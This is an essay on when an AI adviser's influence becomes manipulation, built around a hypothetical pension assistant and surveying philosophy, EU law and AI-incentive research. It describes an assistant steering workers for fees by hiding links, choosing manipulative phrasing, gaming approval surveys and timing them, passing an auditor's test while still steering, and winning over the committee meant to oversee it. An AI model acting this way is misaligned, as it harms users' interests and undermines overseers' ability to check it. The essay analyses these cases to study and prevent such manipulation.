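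This duty greatly limits steering but doesn't end it. Suppose only two tests are available for 100 workers, 30 of whom are suited to the target plan. The first test passes all 30 suited workers and 10 unsuited ones, while the second passes 20 suited workers and nobody else. Each gives 90 workers the right answer, but 40 take the plan after the first and 20 after the second. Choosing between the tests means deciding whether it is worse to take an unsuitable plan or to miss a suitable one, and an assistant that earns fees will judge that missing one is worse. Sceptics take such cases as a sign that counsel and manipulation can't be separated. A practical difficulty is that the assistant may be the only party that knows a better test exists.

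### Asking questions instead of nudging

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, wants AI to ask people questions instead of nudging them. The Cosmos Institute, which published *Brave New Nudge*, funded the work. Koralus accepts that people will need AI to cope with a growing number of complicated decisions. He objects to AI nudging partly because personalised nudges are hard to hold to account. If one worker sees a warning about fees and her colleague doesn't, they have no shared experience to base a complaint on. A system that filters choices through its own model of the world also gives people fewer chances to discover that the model is out of date.

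Koralus's alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. Philosophy students often begin by thinking that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks them about somebody who looks at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most students deny that she knows the time, so they revise their definition. Koralus argues that the new view is the student's own, no matter who raised the question.

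He explains this with the idea of "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if it would survive an appropriate range of further questions, whether or not anybody asks them. One of his examples is a customer in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables, which she would also choose after careful thought. A large sign for the most popular dish briefly makes her afraid of missing out, and she orders that instead. She was still free to order anything on the menu, but her choice wouldn't survive further questions.

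This standard catches cases on the pension website that the other accounts miss, where workers' choices were reasonable given what they had thought about but not stable. A worker who answered the question about withdrawals first and ended up with bonds would change her mind if somebody asked her to consider shares with a guaranteed income. Many of the 30 unsuited workers would drop the target if somebody asked about their job plans after the suitability test.

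Questions can steer too, as the worker's own case shows. Koralus admits that merely asking questions doesn't guarantee autonomy, and that a tutor's own opinion will guide which questions come up. He relies on several safeguards:

- The AI must itself be seeking the truth and aim at a judgement that is stable for the user, with no conclusion it is trying to sell.
- The range of questions comes from what he calls inquiry complexes, structured sets of questions that a community of inquirers has come to regard as important for a subject. Users choose which communities to draw on.
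- Users own and control their systems, keep their deliberations private, and can pick from competing products.

The AI's aim matters most and is the hardest to verify, because an assistant steering users towards a particular choice can still ask questions that sound fair. Auditors can compare its questions with the communities' lists of accepted ones and see, for example, that it never asked a listed question about job plans when advising on pensions. Competition helps only if users can recognise good questioning. Koralus expects products to compete partly on ease of use and on how well they suit the user's personality, which might favour a pleasant adviser over a probing one.

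Even honest questioning may not determine which option a person chooses. Koralus says that a tutor and a student can both reach equilibrium and still disagree. If a single worker could settle on either a guaranteed income or flexible withdrawals, depending on which questions came first, an assistant could order its questions to lead her to the option it preferred, and no further question would change her mind. Koralus outlines the features a questioning system would need but doesn't test one, so nobody yet knows how common these cases would be.

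### The line in EU law

European law also looks at whether an influence impairs a person's decision. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if the technique

- has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
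- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to a machine. Before the Act became law, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed interpreting it in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, as Carroll and colleagues describe them. They considered covertness a useful but fallible proxy for manipulation and warned against tying the two too closely together. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could attribute intention to an AI based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, much as negligence law depends on what harm someone should have foreseen.

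Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is broader in one respect, because it doesn't require harm. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidelines on three practices the article names: giving some choices more prominence, asking again after a user has already decided, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. But the article covers only platforms that spread their users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so an employer's pension website would probably not count. It also exempts most small firms and doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

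Much of what the pension assistant does would therefore fall outside both articles. Steering workers into a plan that makes them richer causes no significant harm, so the AI Act permits it however strong the steering is. The openly described suitability test is hard to call manipulative or deceptive, and it gives workers more information than they had. It is less clear how the Act treats small losses. *Manipulation and the AI Act* notes that harm can build up over time, as when people lose years to mindless scrolling. If the assistant costs each of a million workers 20 dollars a year, a court would have to decide whether the total is a significant harm to the group.

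## The view that what matters is who has the power to steer

EU law considers how an influence affected a person's decision. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, ask instead who was in a position to influence it. They often use the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him, and the master could change his mind at any time. Republicans conclude that the slave is unfree even if the master never interferes.

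### Unchecked power

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known modern version of the view. He says that one party dominates another in a choice to the extent that it has a power to interfere in that choice and the other doesn't control that power. As Schmidt (2017) explains in *The Power to Nudge*, such a power can make people unfree even if nobody uses it. But interference that a person controls leaves her free. In one of Pettit's examples, somebody who wants to eat less sugar gives her partner the key to her candy cabinet. The partner keeps her from the candy, but she controls this interference because she can get the key back at 24 hours' notice.

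Suppose the pension assistant can get nine in ten workers into any one of the eight plans, but for now shows everyone a plain alphabetical list. Under the views described so far, a worker has little to complain about, because every plan is open to her, her empowerment is 3 bits, and nobody has bypassed her reasoning. Under Pettit's view, she has a complaint if the firm could start steering tomorrow and nobody could stop it. She would have the same complaint even if the assistant steered her into the plan that leaves her 100,000 dollars richer.

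"Interference" suggests blocking or threatening, and the assistant does neither. Schmidt uses a broader term, "alien control", for any power to influence a person's life that that person doesn't control. The term covers steering, but also the influence of a persuasive friend or a popular author, so the view has to allow for degrees. An assistant that can move most workers to whichever plan it chooses has a great deal of power over them, while someone whose brochure moves two in a hundred has very little.

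### Nudging by governments

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff used Pettit's account against libertarian paternalism in 2012. In a passage that Schmidt quotes, he argues that nudging policies increase a government's arbitrary power over its citizens, so that "the mere mandate to enact these policies decreases liberty". If he is right, citizens lose liberty even if the nudges are well-meant, and even if the government never uses them.

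Thaler and Sunstein can answer that the right to opt out is a form of control, since a worker who can untick a box can decide whether the default applies to her, but she has to notice the box first. Hausman and Welch compare a driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine with somebody who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver resents the law and knows what to campaign against, while the man brushing his teeth doesn't know there is anything to resist.

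Schmidt accepts the republican standard but denies that nudging must violate it. He argues that if nudging is transparent and under democratic control, citizens control the power to nudge, so it is no longer alien. They don't need to approve every nudge themselves, just as they don't oversee every traffic rule, as long as somebody does so on their behalf. They also don't need to intervene all the time. A rider can leave the reins alone while her horse is going the right way and still be in control, because she would pull them if the horse turned.

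Schmidt's *The power to nudge can we democratise choice environments?* (2018) mentions a default that came about in roughly this way. In February 2018 the first chamber of the Dutch parliament voted 38 to 36 to make every citizen an organ donor unless they opt out. The members debated it in public, and voters who dislike the result know who is responsible.

He also argues that anyone who worries about alien control should often want more public nudging. Private companies already nudge people, often opaquely and without any democratic control, and public nudging can limit their power to do so. A parliament could, for example, require every pension website to preselect the same low-fee plan. The firm would then no longer choose the default, although its assistant would still control the order of the options, the wording and the suitability tests.

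### What control over an AI architect would need

The Dutch default is one rule for everyone, but personalised pages are harder to hold to account, as Koralus points out. The workers could elect a committee, but it couldn't read everything. At five minutes each, a million sessions a year would take about forty full-time readers.

The committee would do better to control the assistant's target. It would have to know what the assistant is optimising, have the authority to change it, and be able to check that the change took effect. It needs to check because a firm could announce a new target and quietly leave the fees in the assistant's reward.

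The assistant can influence the people who are meant to control it, which is a harder problem. A rider controls her horse because it can't change where she wants to go. But if an assistant persuades workers that its target is the best plan, they will have no wish to steer it elsewhere. To an outsider, this looks the same as an assistant that was already pursuing what the workers wanted. The committee members have pensions too, and they may rely on the assistant for reports about its own performance. An optimizer rewarded for the committee's approval could win the committee over and so satisfy a requirement of democratic control only formally. The committee therefore needs information that the assistant has no part in producing.

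Even an independent committee protects workers mainly as a group. If it votes six to five for a high-growth target, the assistant will also steer the workers who wanted security, and one vote among a million gives each of them almost no say. Republicans can reply that the same is true of traffic laws, but a speed limit doesn't change a driver's mind about where to go. It seems reasonable to give each worker a switch that turns the steering off and shows her the plain list, much as the owner of the candy can ask for her key back.

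### Changing the target

The republican view suggests a test. Hold the worker and the eight plans fixed, change the architect's target, and see whether her choice changes too. Nobody can run the same worker through the website twice for the first time, so an auditor would divide workers at random into groups and assign the assistant a different target for each group. Here are invented results for two assistants, per hundred workers:

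| | Take plan A | Take plan B | Take another plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant, target A | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| First assistant, target B | 2 | 90 | 8 |
| Second assistant, target A | 62 | 10 | 28 |
| Second assistant, target B | 58 | 13 | 29 |

Most workers take plan A when either assistant has A as its target. But changing the target lowers A's share by 88 points with the first assistant and by only 4 with the second. The second assistant's workers probably have their own reasons for liking plan A, such as low fees.

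At most 10 workers in 100 fail to follow the first assistant to A, and at most 10 fail to follow it to B, so at least 80 would take whichever of the two plans was its target. If it does equally well with all eight targets, at most 80 workers would fail to follow it at least once. The other 20 or more would take any of the eight plans, depending only on which one the assistant was targeting.

This test identifies steering that is hard to condemn on the previous view. Suppose that plans A and B each suit a different 30 workers in 100, and that workers switch plans only if the new one has at least an even chance of suiting them. If the target is A, the assistant offers the suitability test described earlier, and 60 workers take A. If the target is B, it offers a similar test for B, so 60 take B and nobody takes A. All the workers reasoned correctly from evidence they understood, but their choices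 still followed the target. If an adviser instead gave everyone accurate tests for both plans, the 30 workers suited to A would take A and the 30 suited to B would take B, whatever the firm wanted.

A person's choices can follow the assistant's target without harm. A worker who knows she is bad at saving might ask the assistant to push her towards saving more. Her choices then depend on its target, but she set the target and can change it. The auditor therefore also has to find out whether anyone else could change the target without her agreement.

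An optimizer could pass this test and still steer people. Suppose the firm wants plan C, and the assistant steers 90 workers in 100 into C whatever target the auditor enters in the settings. The shares of A and B barely move, so the auditor finds no steering. The auditor could detect it by comparing the result with the plain alphabetical list, where one worker in eight takes C. A better precaution is to change what the system is rewarded for, as experimenters do when they assign targets to algorithms. This also helps to measure power that the firm isn't using. An assistant that now shows everyone a plain list would pass the test easily, so the auditor should reward it for reaching each assigned target and see how close it gets.

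### Removing the reward for steering

Computer scientists have developed methods for a related purpose, which is to build a system that gains nothing by steering. They start from a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects and some points stand for the system's decision and its reward. The diagram for an assistant that earns fees would have these arrows:

- from the page the assistant shows to what the worker believes and wants
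- from what she believes and wants to the plan she gets
- from the page directly to the plan she gets, because a hidden link can keep her from a plan she wants
- from the plan she gets to the firm's fee, which is the assistant's reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive, which a system has over something if controlling it is a means to a higher reward. To check for one, imagine that the worker's wishes respond to a different page from the one she sees, while everything else stays the same. The assistant has an incentive to control her wishes if, for every policy that is best for it,

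- expected reward with her wishes as a different page would have left them ≠ expected reward as things are.

Suppose the target earns the firm 1,000 dollars in fees and every other plan earns it 200. When the assistant steers nine workers in ten into the target, the firm earns 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 200 = 920 dollars per worker. If the workers instead wanted what the alphabetical list would have led them to want, one in eight would take the target, and the firm would earn ⅛ × 1,000 + ⅞ × 200 = 300 dollars per worker. The two figures differ, so the incentive exists.

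Everitt and colleagues prove that if no path in the diagram runs from the page through her wishes to the reward, there is no such incentive, whatever the figures. If there is such a path, at least one set of figures that fits the diagram produces the incentive. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, so it looks the same whether the fee is one cent or 1,000 dollars.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The system can earn more by making users' opinions more extreme if that makes their clicks easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. Changing those opinions would then earn it nothing, but finding posts users would like would still earn it a reward.

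A year later, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and showed that several earlier proposals were special cases of it. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. People's political beliefs might be an example. The method scores an action only by the effects that don't run through the delicate part. For that part, the designer substitutes what would have happened if the system had taken some default action.

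They illustrate it with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1 point and the short route 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. Under the new objective, the agent scores the short route as if the person were still blocking it, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If it makes random moves one time in ten, it will sometimes knock the person in by accident and then take the short route.

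On the pension website, the delicate part would be what the worker believes and wants, and the default action could be showing the alphabetical list. The assistant then scores every page as if she wanted what that list would have led her to want, so it gets no reward for changing her mind. But the page can also affect her plan directly, so the assistant can still be rewarded for making it harder for her to get the plan she wants. If it hides the link to the other plans, and half of the workers who want one of them give up and take the target, nine workers in sixteen end up with the target and the fee rises from 300 to 650 dollars.

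Replacing the fee solves this. If the assistant scores a point whenever a worker gets the plan she would have wanted after the plain list, the hidden link lowers its score from 100 per cent to 56. But the choice of default now determines which wishes count as the worker's own. Farquhar and colleagues also allow a designer to freeze the delicate part as it was at the start, but that doesn't help with a worker who had no wishes about pensions when she logged on. Experiments alone can't establish what these path-specific scores should be, except for effects one step ahead. The designer needs a simulation or further assumptions, for instance about what the worker would have wanted after eight annual reviews that never took place.

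An assistant built this way is indifferent to the worker's wishes but doesn't try to avoid affecting them, so even a tiny reward for something else could decide how it influences her. A republican would add that the method changes the master's motives but not his power. The firm could restore the fee by editing a line of code, and the assistant would be as good at steering as before. So the method also needs some outside control over the objective.

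### Whether an indifferent AI could teach

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that would learn roughly as the brain does, raises a different problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He considers an AI that gives people relevant information but has no stake in what they end up wanting. He thinks the idea has a lot going for it and fits people's intuitions about manipulation, but he rejects it. The most important job he sees for such an AI is to discover difficult truths and explain them, and he doubts that it could explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood.

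A worker might think, for example, that a fee of 2 per cent a year costs her 2 per cent of her savings. On a lump sum left alone for 40 years, it costs about 55 per cent, because 0.98 to the power of 40 is about 0.45. A good teacher who notices her mistake tries an explanation and, if it fails, tries another. This is optimisation aimed at her beliefs. An assistant that scores every page as if her beliefs stayed the same doesn't score an explanation higher for working. Once she understands the fee, she will probably want a different plan, so a rule can't simply allow influence on beliefs and forbid influence on wishes.

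A commenter on Byrnes's post replies that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully without aiming for any particular conclusion. Suppose one explanation leads 50 workers in 100 to answer a question about fees correctly, and another leads 80. An assistant rewarded for correct answers picks the second. Many workers then leave an expensive plan, but they would do the same whichever plan the firm wanted to sell, so their choices pass the changed-target test. The reply seems to answer the objection for facts as clear as the fee.

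But somebody has to decide which questions count. If a firm sets ten questions about the dangers of running out of money and none about fees, the workers will understand the evidence for a guaranteed income very well. It would help if someone with no stake in the sale wrote the questions before the assistant met the worker. Another commenter points out that a conspiracy theorist also sincerely wants people to understand, so a teacher that isn't aiming for a particular choice can still mislead people if it is wrong.

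Another suggestion in the same discussion is to let an AI influence people's beliefs only on questions they have asked, and without regard to what they will do as a result. The assistant could work hard to explain fees to a worker who asks about them, but it couldn't pick an explanation because of the plan it would lead her to buy. The commenter concedes that this would make some answers worse. It also wouldn't help a worker who doesn't know enough to ask about fees, unless the rule allowed the assistant to raise the subject openly.

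Byrnes offers no opinion on whether his objection applies to language models. They might be an easier case, because a model can learn how to explain fees from textbooks whose authors wanted readers to understand, and it needs no stake in what the worker concludes. Byrnes doubts that there is a principled line between advice and manipulation.

### Steering by accident

An AI can still steer people after its incentive to do so has been removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommender picked articles at random. A good recommender shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation makes them like it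 more.

An assistant might do the same to pensions. Suppose it earns points only for short sessions, and it lists the guaranteed-income plan first because that plan takes one paragraph to explain. It earns no points for selling the plan, but each year 5 per cent of workers on other plans switch to it. If one worker in eight started with the plan and nobody leaves it, 42 per cent have it after eight years and 69 per cent after twenty. The path-specific method wouldn't correct this, because it takes the worker's present wishes as the starting point for each new decision. The changed-target test wouldn't detect it either, because the assistant would cause the same drift whichever plan the firm wanted workers to choose.

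Republicans can partly answer this by saying that domination requires somebody who could impose their will, and an accident imposes nobody's will. Accidental steering is also less dangerous in one respect, because it doesn't adapt when workers become wary of it. But this answer fails once someone at the firm sees the figures, because the firm can then stop the drift or let it continue. If nobody can overrule its decision, the firm has the unchecked power that republicans object to.

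Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. One example can show that something is unstable, but they know of no way to prove that it is stable. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many sides. Preferences about pensions seem less stable. If Sunstein and Thaler are right about car insurance in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, a default can determine what most people choose even when nobody meant it to steer them.

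## The view that a choice is one's own if one would endorse how it came about

Some philosophers think that whether a choice is a person's own depends on her attitude to how it came about. Suppose a worker learns that she joined her pension plan because a box on the website was already ticked. She may be glad, perhaps because she had been meaning to join for years. A colleague enrolled the same way might be furious. On this view, only the first worker's choice was her own. How the website worked and who controlled it matter only through what each worker thinks of them, or would think if she knew.

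### Wanting to want the plan

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguished wanting something from wanting that desire to be the one that moves you. An unwilling addict wants a drug, but he also wants to stay clean, and he wants that desire to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he would rather not act on, so Frankfurt says that his will isn't free. On this view, having a free will means being free to will what one wants to will (Pomona College course notes).

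Suppose the assistant has steered a worker into the flexible plan. She wants flexibility, and she is happy to be someone who acts on that desire. On Frankfurt's account, this is enough to make the choice her own, because what matters is whether her desires fit together now, not where they came from. But the assistant could have supplied both desires, by selling her the plan and then telling her that independent people like her value flexibility. Hyun (1999) makes this objection in general terms in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*. Desires about desires may themselves come from indoctrination or manipulation, so appealing to them can never guarantee that a choice is autonomous.

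Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has no view about which of his desires should move him, and whose will therefore isn't free either. Many workers may be like this about pensions. They may never have asked whether their caution or their optimism should guide them. By this standard, steering such a worker doesn't take away her freedom, because her will wasn't free in this matter to begin with.

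Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), puts more weight on a person's capacity to reflect critically on her desires and then accept them or try to change them. She is autonomous if she has this capacity and other people have not subverted her reflection. The contented worker therefore counts as autonomous if she could still step back and change her mind, unless the assistant secured her contentment by deceiving her about the plan's drawbacks. Dworkin allows an autonomous person to want anything, even to live at someone else's command, so a worker who thinks it over and decides to let the assistant pick her pension can remain autonomous.

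### Looking back at the process

The philosopher John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, moved the question from the desire to its history. As Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, explains, Christman started from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts and added the process by which a person acquires her beliefs and desires. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his main condition. In the worker's case, Christman's account requires roughly that

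- she did not resist the development of her desire for the plan when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had
- her lack of resistance isn't due to something that inhibits self-reflection
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Suppose the firm shows two contented workers its records. The records show that the assistant tried forty opening sentences and chose one about family debts because people whose parents had debts respond to it. One worker says she needed the push. The other says she would have closed the page if she had known. Both have the same plan and saw the same sentence, but only the first worker's desire for the plan is autonomous. The second may still decide to keep her plan, since disliking how she came to want it doesn't make it a bad plan. If she reconsiders with the records in front of her and still wants the plan,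 her desire has a new history, which she may not object to.

Christman's condition can explain what is wrong with the suitability test described earlier, which labels 30 unsuited workers in every 100 a "good match". Nothing about the test is hidden, but an unsuited worker might well object if she learned that an equally short test would have caught her problem. Her objection depends on that comparison, though, and she would have little to complain about if the alternative were no test at all.

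A person also has to know herself well enough to answer. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, later worried that accounts built on self-reflection seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. A worker may sincerely say she would have resisted the sentence about debts when in fact she would have gone along with it.

Long-run influence is an even harder case because it can change the standards by which people judge it. Christman accepts that nobody is self-made, so he can't object just because a person's values came from somebody else. Suppose an assistant advises a worker for thirty years and each year makes her slightly more willing to trust it. Each year she approves of the previous year's advice, partly because earlier advice changed her. Thirty years earlier, she might have been appalled by the result. Her choices fail Christman's second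 condition if the assistant dulled her ability to reflect, but she may instead have become a careful thinker with different values.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein use a simpler version of the idea in *Nudge*, where they say that their policies should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, illustrates the standard with two examples. Edna, a professor, wants to join her university's pension plan but never gets around to it, and she is very glad when the university starts to enrol staff automatically. Ted, a smoker, wishes he could quit. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset him so much that he does, and he is glad too. Both wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards.

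Sunstein admits that other cases are harder. Suppose Mary's default health insurance is a cheap Bronze plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the default were an expensive Gold plan, she would prefer that instead. She would approve of either default, so the architect can't use her approval to choose between them. Sunstein concludes that the architect has to investigate people's welfare more directly, or find out what informed people choose when they choose actively. He thinks the standard still helps, because it rules out any plan that Mary would end up disliking.

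This standard is also weaker than Christman's because people judge only the result, not how they reached it. If the university had enrolled Edna by falsely telling her that the law required it, she might still judge herself better off.

### Whether a rational self waits beneath the errors

One way to settle Mary's case is to ask what she would prefer if she made no mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein seem to rely on something like this when they describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists are supposed to look past the shell to find the agent's preferences. But nobody has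 explained how this agent would think, or why it would have a settled preference about everything.

In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and some money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and then asked what they would sell it for valued it at a median of $7.12. It seems irrational for the two ways of asking to produce such different values, but the difference doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

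In one thought experiment, Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. "SuperReasoner" has Joe's tastes, but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by following it. So removing all of Joe's errors may leave the influence of the display untouched. If rationality required ranking cake and fruit the same way wherever they are displayed, SuperReasoner might have to make up a ranking, and there would be little reason to call it Joe's.

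Sunstein replies that it is often reasonable to think people have preferences that their choices fail to satisfy, because they lack information or are biased. Edna is one example, and he thinks a nudge can help her reach her goal much as satellite navigation helps a driver. He and Thaler accept the charge of paternalism, and he says they introduced the standard to limit what paternalists may aim for, not to escape that charge.

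Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, answers with another of Sunstein's own cases. Thomas is unsure about an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be happy either way. But suppose Thomas agrees and then, shortly before the operation, reads a website that stresses the risks. He may then wish he had refused. His judgement about what makes him better off depends on how someone describes the operation, so it can't determine how the doctor should describe it.

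Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that economists can correct people's preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. They can rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on an ideal process of reasoning. This may answer the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't establish what the mug is worth, because a student who values it at $3.12 however the question is asked is as consistent as one who always values it at $7.12.

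The criticism therefore has more force against some kinds of steering than others. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has made a mistake. The same is true of a worker who picks the more expensive of two identical index funds, and an assistant that moves her to the cheaper one can reasonably claim that she would agree. That claim is harder to justify when the assistant steers her choice between a guaranteed income and flexible withdrawals, because she may have no settled view to discover.

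### Steering only as she would approve

As an objective for the pension assistant, the view becomes

- maximise the worker's savings, or whatever else the assistant is for
- provided that she would approve of how it influenced her if she knew.

This objective has advantages over the earlier ones. It lets a worker who knows she is bad at saving ask for a hard push, which a ban on influencing her by anything except reasons would forbid. It also forbids a well-meant trick that she would resent. But the assistant can't observe what she would approve of, so the designers must have it measure something else instead, and an optimizer can exploit each of the obvious substitutes.

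The easiest way to find out whether a worker endorses how her choice came about is to ask her afterwards. Suppose 95 workers in 100 approve whether the assistant steers them into plan A or plan B. Both plans then pass this test, and the assistant picks the one with the higher fee. It can also choose when to ask, since a worker in a risky plan is more likely to approve in a month when the stock market has gone up.

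Asking people beforehand, with the method disclosed, avoids some of this, but the wording of the question can still influence the answer. "May we highlight the plan that suits most people like you?" and "May we show you the page that sold this plan to most of your colleagues?" could describe the same software, and an assistant that needs permission will learn which wording gets it. Even careful researchers can word a question in a way that affects the answer. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent agreed that they did. His question began by saying that many people believe they have one, which Sugden calls "a classic nudge in itself".

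The designers could instead work out what an idealised version of the worker would approve of, but then they must decide which of her attitudes to correct. Infante and colleagues describe a method that other economists proposed for doctors who must choose for unconscious patients. It uses a patient's earlier answers to estimate how much extra weight she gives to losses, then removes that weight as a bias. Suppose a worker can have $500,000 for certain, or an even chance of $400,000 or $640,000. If she measures from $500,000 and counts losses double, she refuses the gamble, because it offers a gain of $140,000 against a loss that feels like $200,000. With the extra weight removed, the loss counts as only $100,000, so her idealised self accepts. A firm that earns more from the risky plan can call her caution a bias, a firm that sells the certain plan can call it a reasonable fear of being poor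 at 80, and each can report that she would have approved. Sceptics discussed under the next view raise a similar problem for any adviser that relies on what people would think after ideal reflection.

### When the machine can change the judge

Some computer scientists have studied what happens when an AI can change the person whose judgement it is supposed to satisfy. Designers usually model a machine's decisions with a single reward function, which scores every action by the same standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a different reward function for each state of mind a person might be in. The machine's actions can change the person's state of mind, and the same action may score high in one state and low in another.

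In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob gives the first showing −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives every further showing +100. Suppose doing nothing scores zero. Over three steps, a system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him, because that earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points. A system that scores every step by his final opinion will convert him even if there is just one step, because the converted Bob gives that step +100. The pension assistant's survey works the same way. A system that scores every step by his first opinion leaves Bob alone. But if he was a conspiracy theorist to begin with, it keeps him one, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind.

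Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what she thought before the AI changed her |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in her first views |
| What she would have thought at each moment without the AI | Gives up on helping her views improve, and can still reward influence |
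| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves her views to develop as they would have anyway | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| The person's about the next step only | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One state of mind that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it |
| Every state of mind she could reach, each of which must find the AI at least as good as its absence | Often permits only doing nothing |

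They conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The last one errs toward caution. It would let the pension assistant move a worker between identical funds to save fees, since she would be better off by any view she might come to hold. But the assistant couldn't steer her from a guaranteed income to flexible withdrawals if she could reach any state of mind in which she would rather it had left her alone.

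The examples are simple, but one is enough to show that an objective can fail. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look good. A worker with the same numbers as Bob might hate reading about fees until she understands them and then be glad that somebody made her start.

People in Carroll and colleagues' model can score what the AI does, but they can't directly score being changed by it, and that judgment matters to Christman. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding such scores might help to capture which influence is legitimate. The original Bob could then object to the conversion itself. But the converted Bob might be grateful for it, and the designers would still have to decide whose score to use.

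### Limits on how far an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that this isn't bad in itself. They object that the most cautious of the eight objectives would often recommend doing nothing. In their proposal, an AI maximises its estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- It may create only so much conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values.
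- When she looks back at the end of the period, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a set level.
- Her preferences may move only so far, and so fast, from where they would have been under a comparison policy.
- Her factual errors on matters that affect her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it must favour keeping her options open.

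The second limit, reflective endorsement, comes closest to the view in this section. But it uses the preferences a person has at the end, so the converted Bob would satisfy it. The third limit therefore has to stop the AI from producing a person who approves of whatever it did. That limit could prevent a conversion as drastic as Bob's, and the rule about factual errors would help if the conspiracy theories were false.

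Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch. They leave open how to measure preferences, how much change to allow and which comparison policy to use. A comparison with no intervention might suit a pension website, but they say it would be wrong for someone whose current preferences come from addiction.

The formula for the third limit also compares average preferences, so it can miss influence that leaves the average unchanged. Suppose a firm earns high fees on its safest and riskiest plans and almost nothing on a mixed plan that the worker would otherwise want. If the assistant tosses a coin and pushes her towards one extreme or the other, her average taste for risk stays the same, and the measured influence is zero. To detect this, the formula would have to compare the full distribution of preferences she might end up with.

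Even a better formula would do little to protect a worker who is nearly undecided. If she values the guaranteed income at 501 points and the flexible plan at 500, a two-point push toward the flexible plan changes her choice and, as a result, much about her old age. Any limit loose enough to let the assistant explain fees to her would probably allow that push, and she would probably approve of it afterwards.

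## The view that no principled line can be drawn

An adviser may change which plan a worker wants by explaining the fees, or by telling her that her children will resent her for picking a cheap plan. Most people would call the explanation counsel and the remark manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes argues that nobody has defined this distinction precisely enough to build it into an AI, and he suspects that nobody can. He is looking for what John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, calls a "True Name", which for Byrnes means a definition that holds up even when an optimizer searches for ways around it.

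### Tracing an action back to somebody's will

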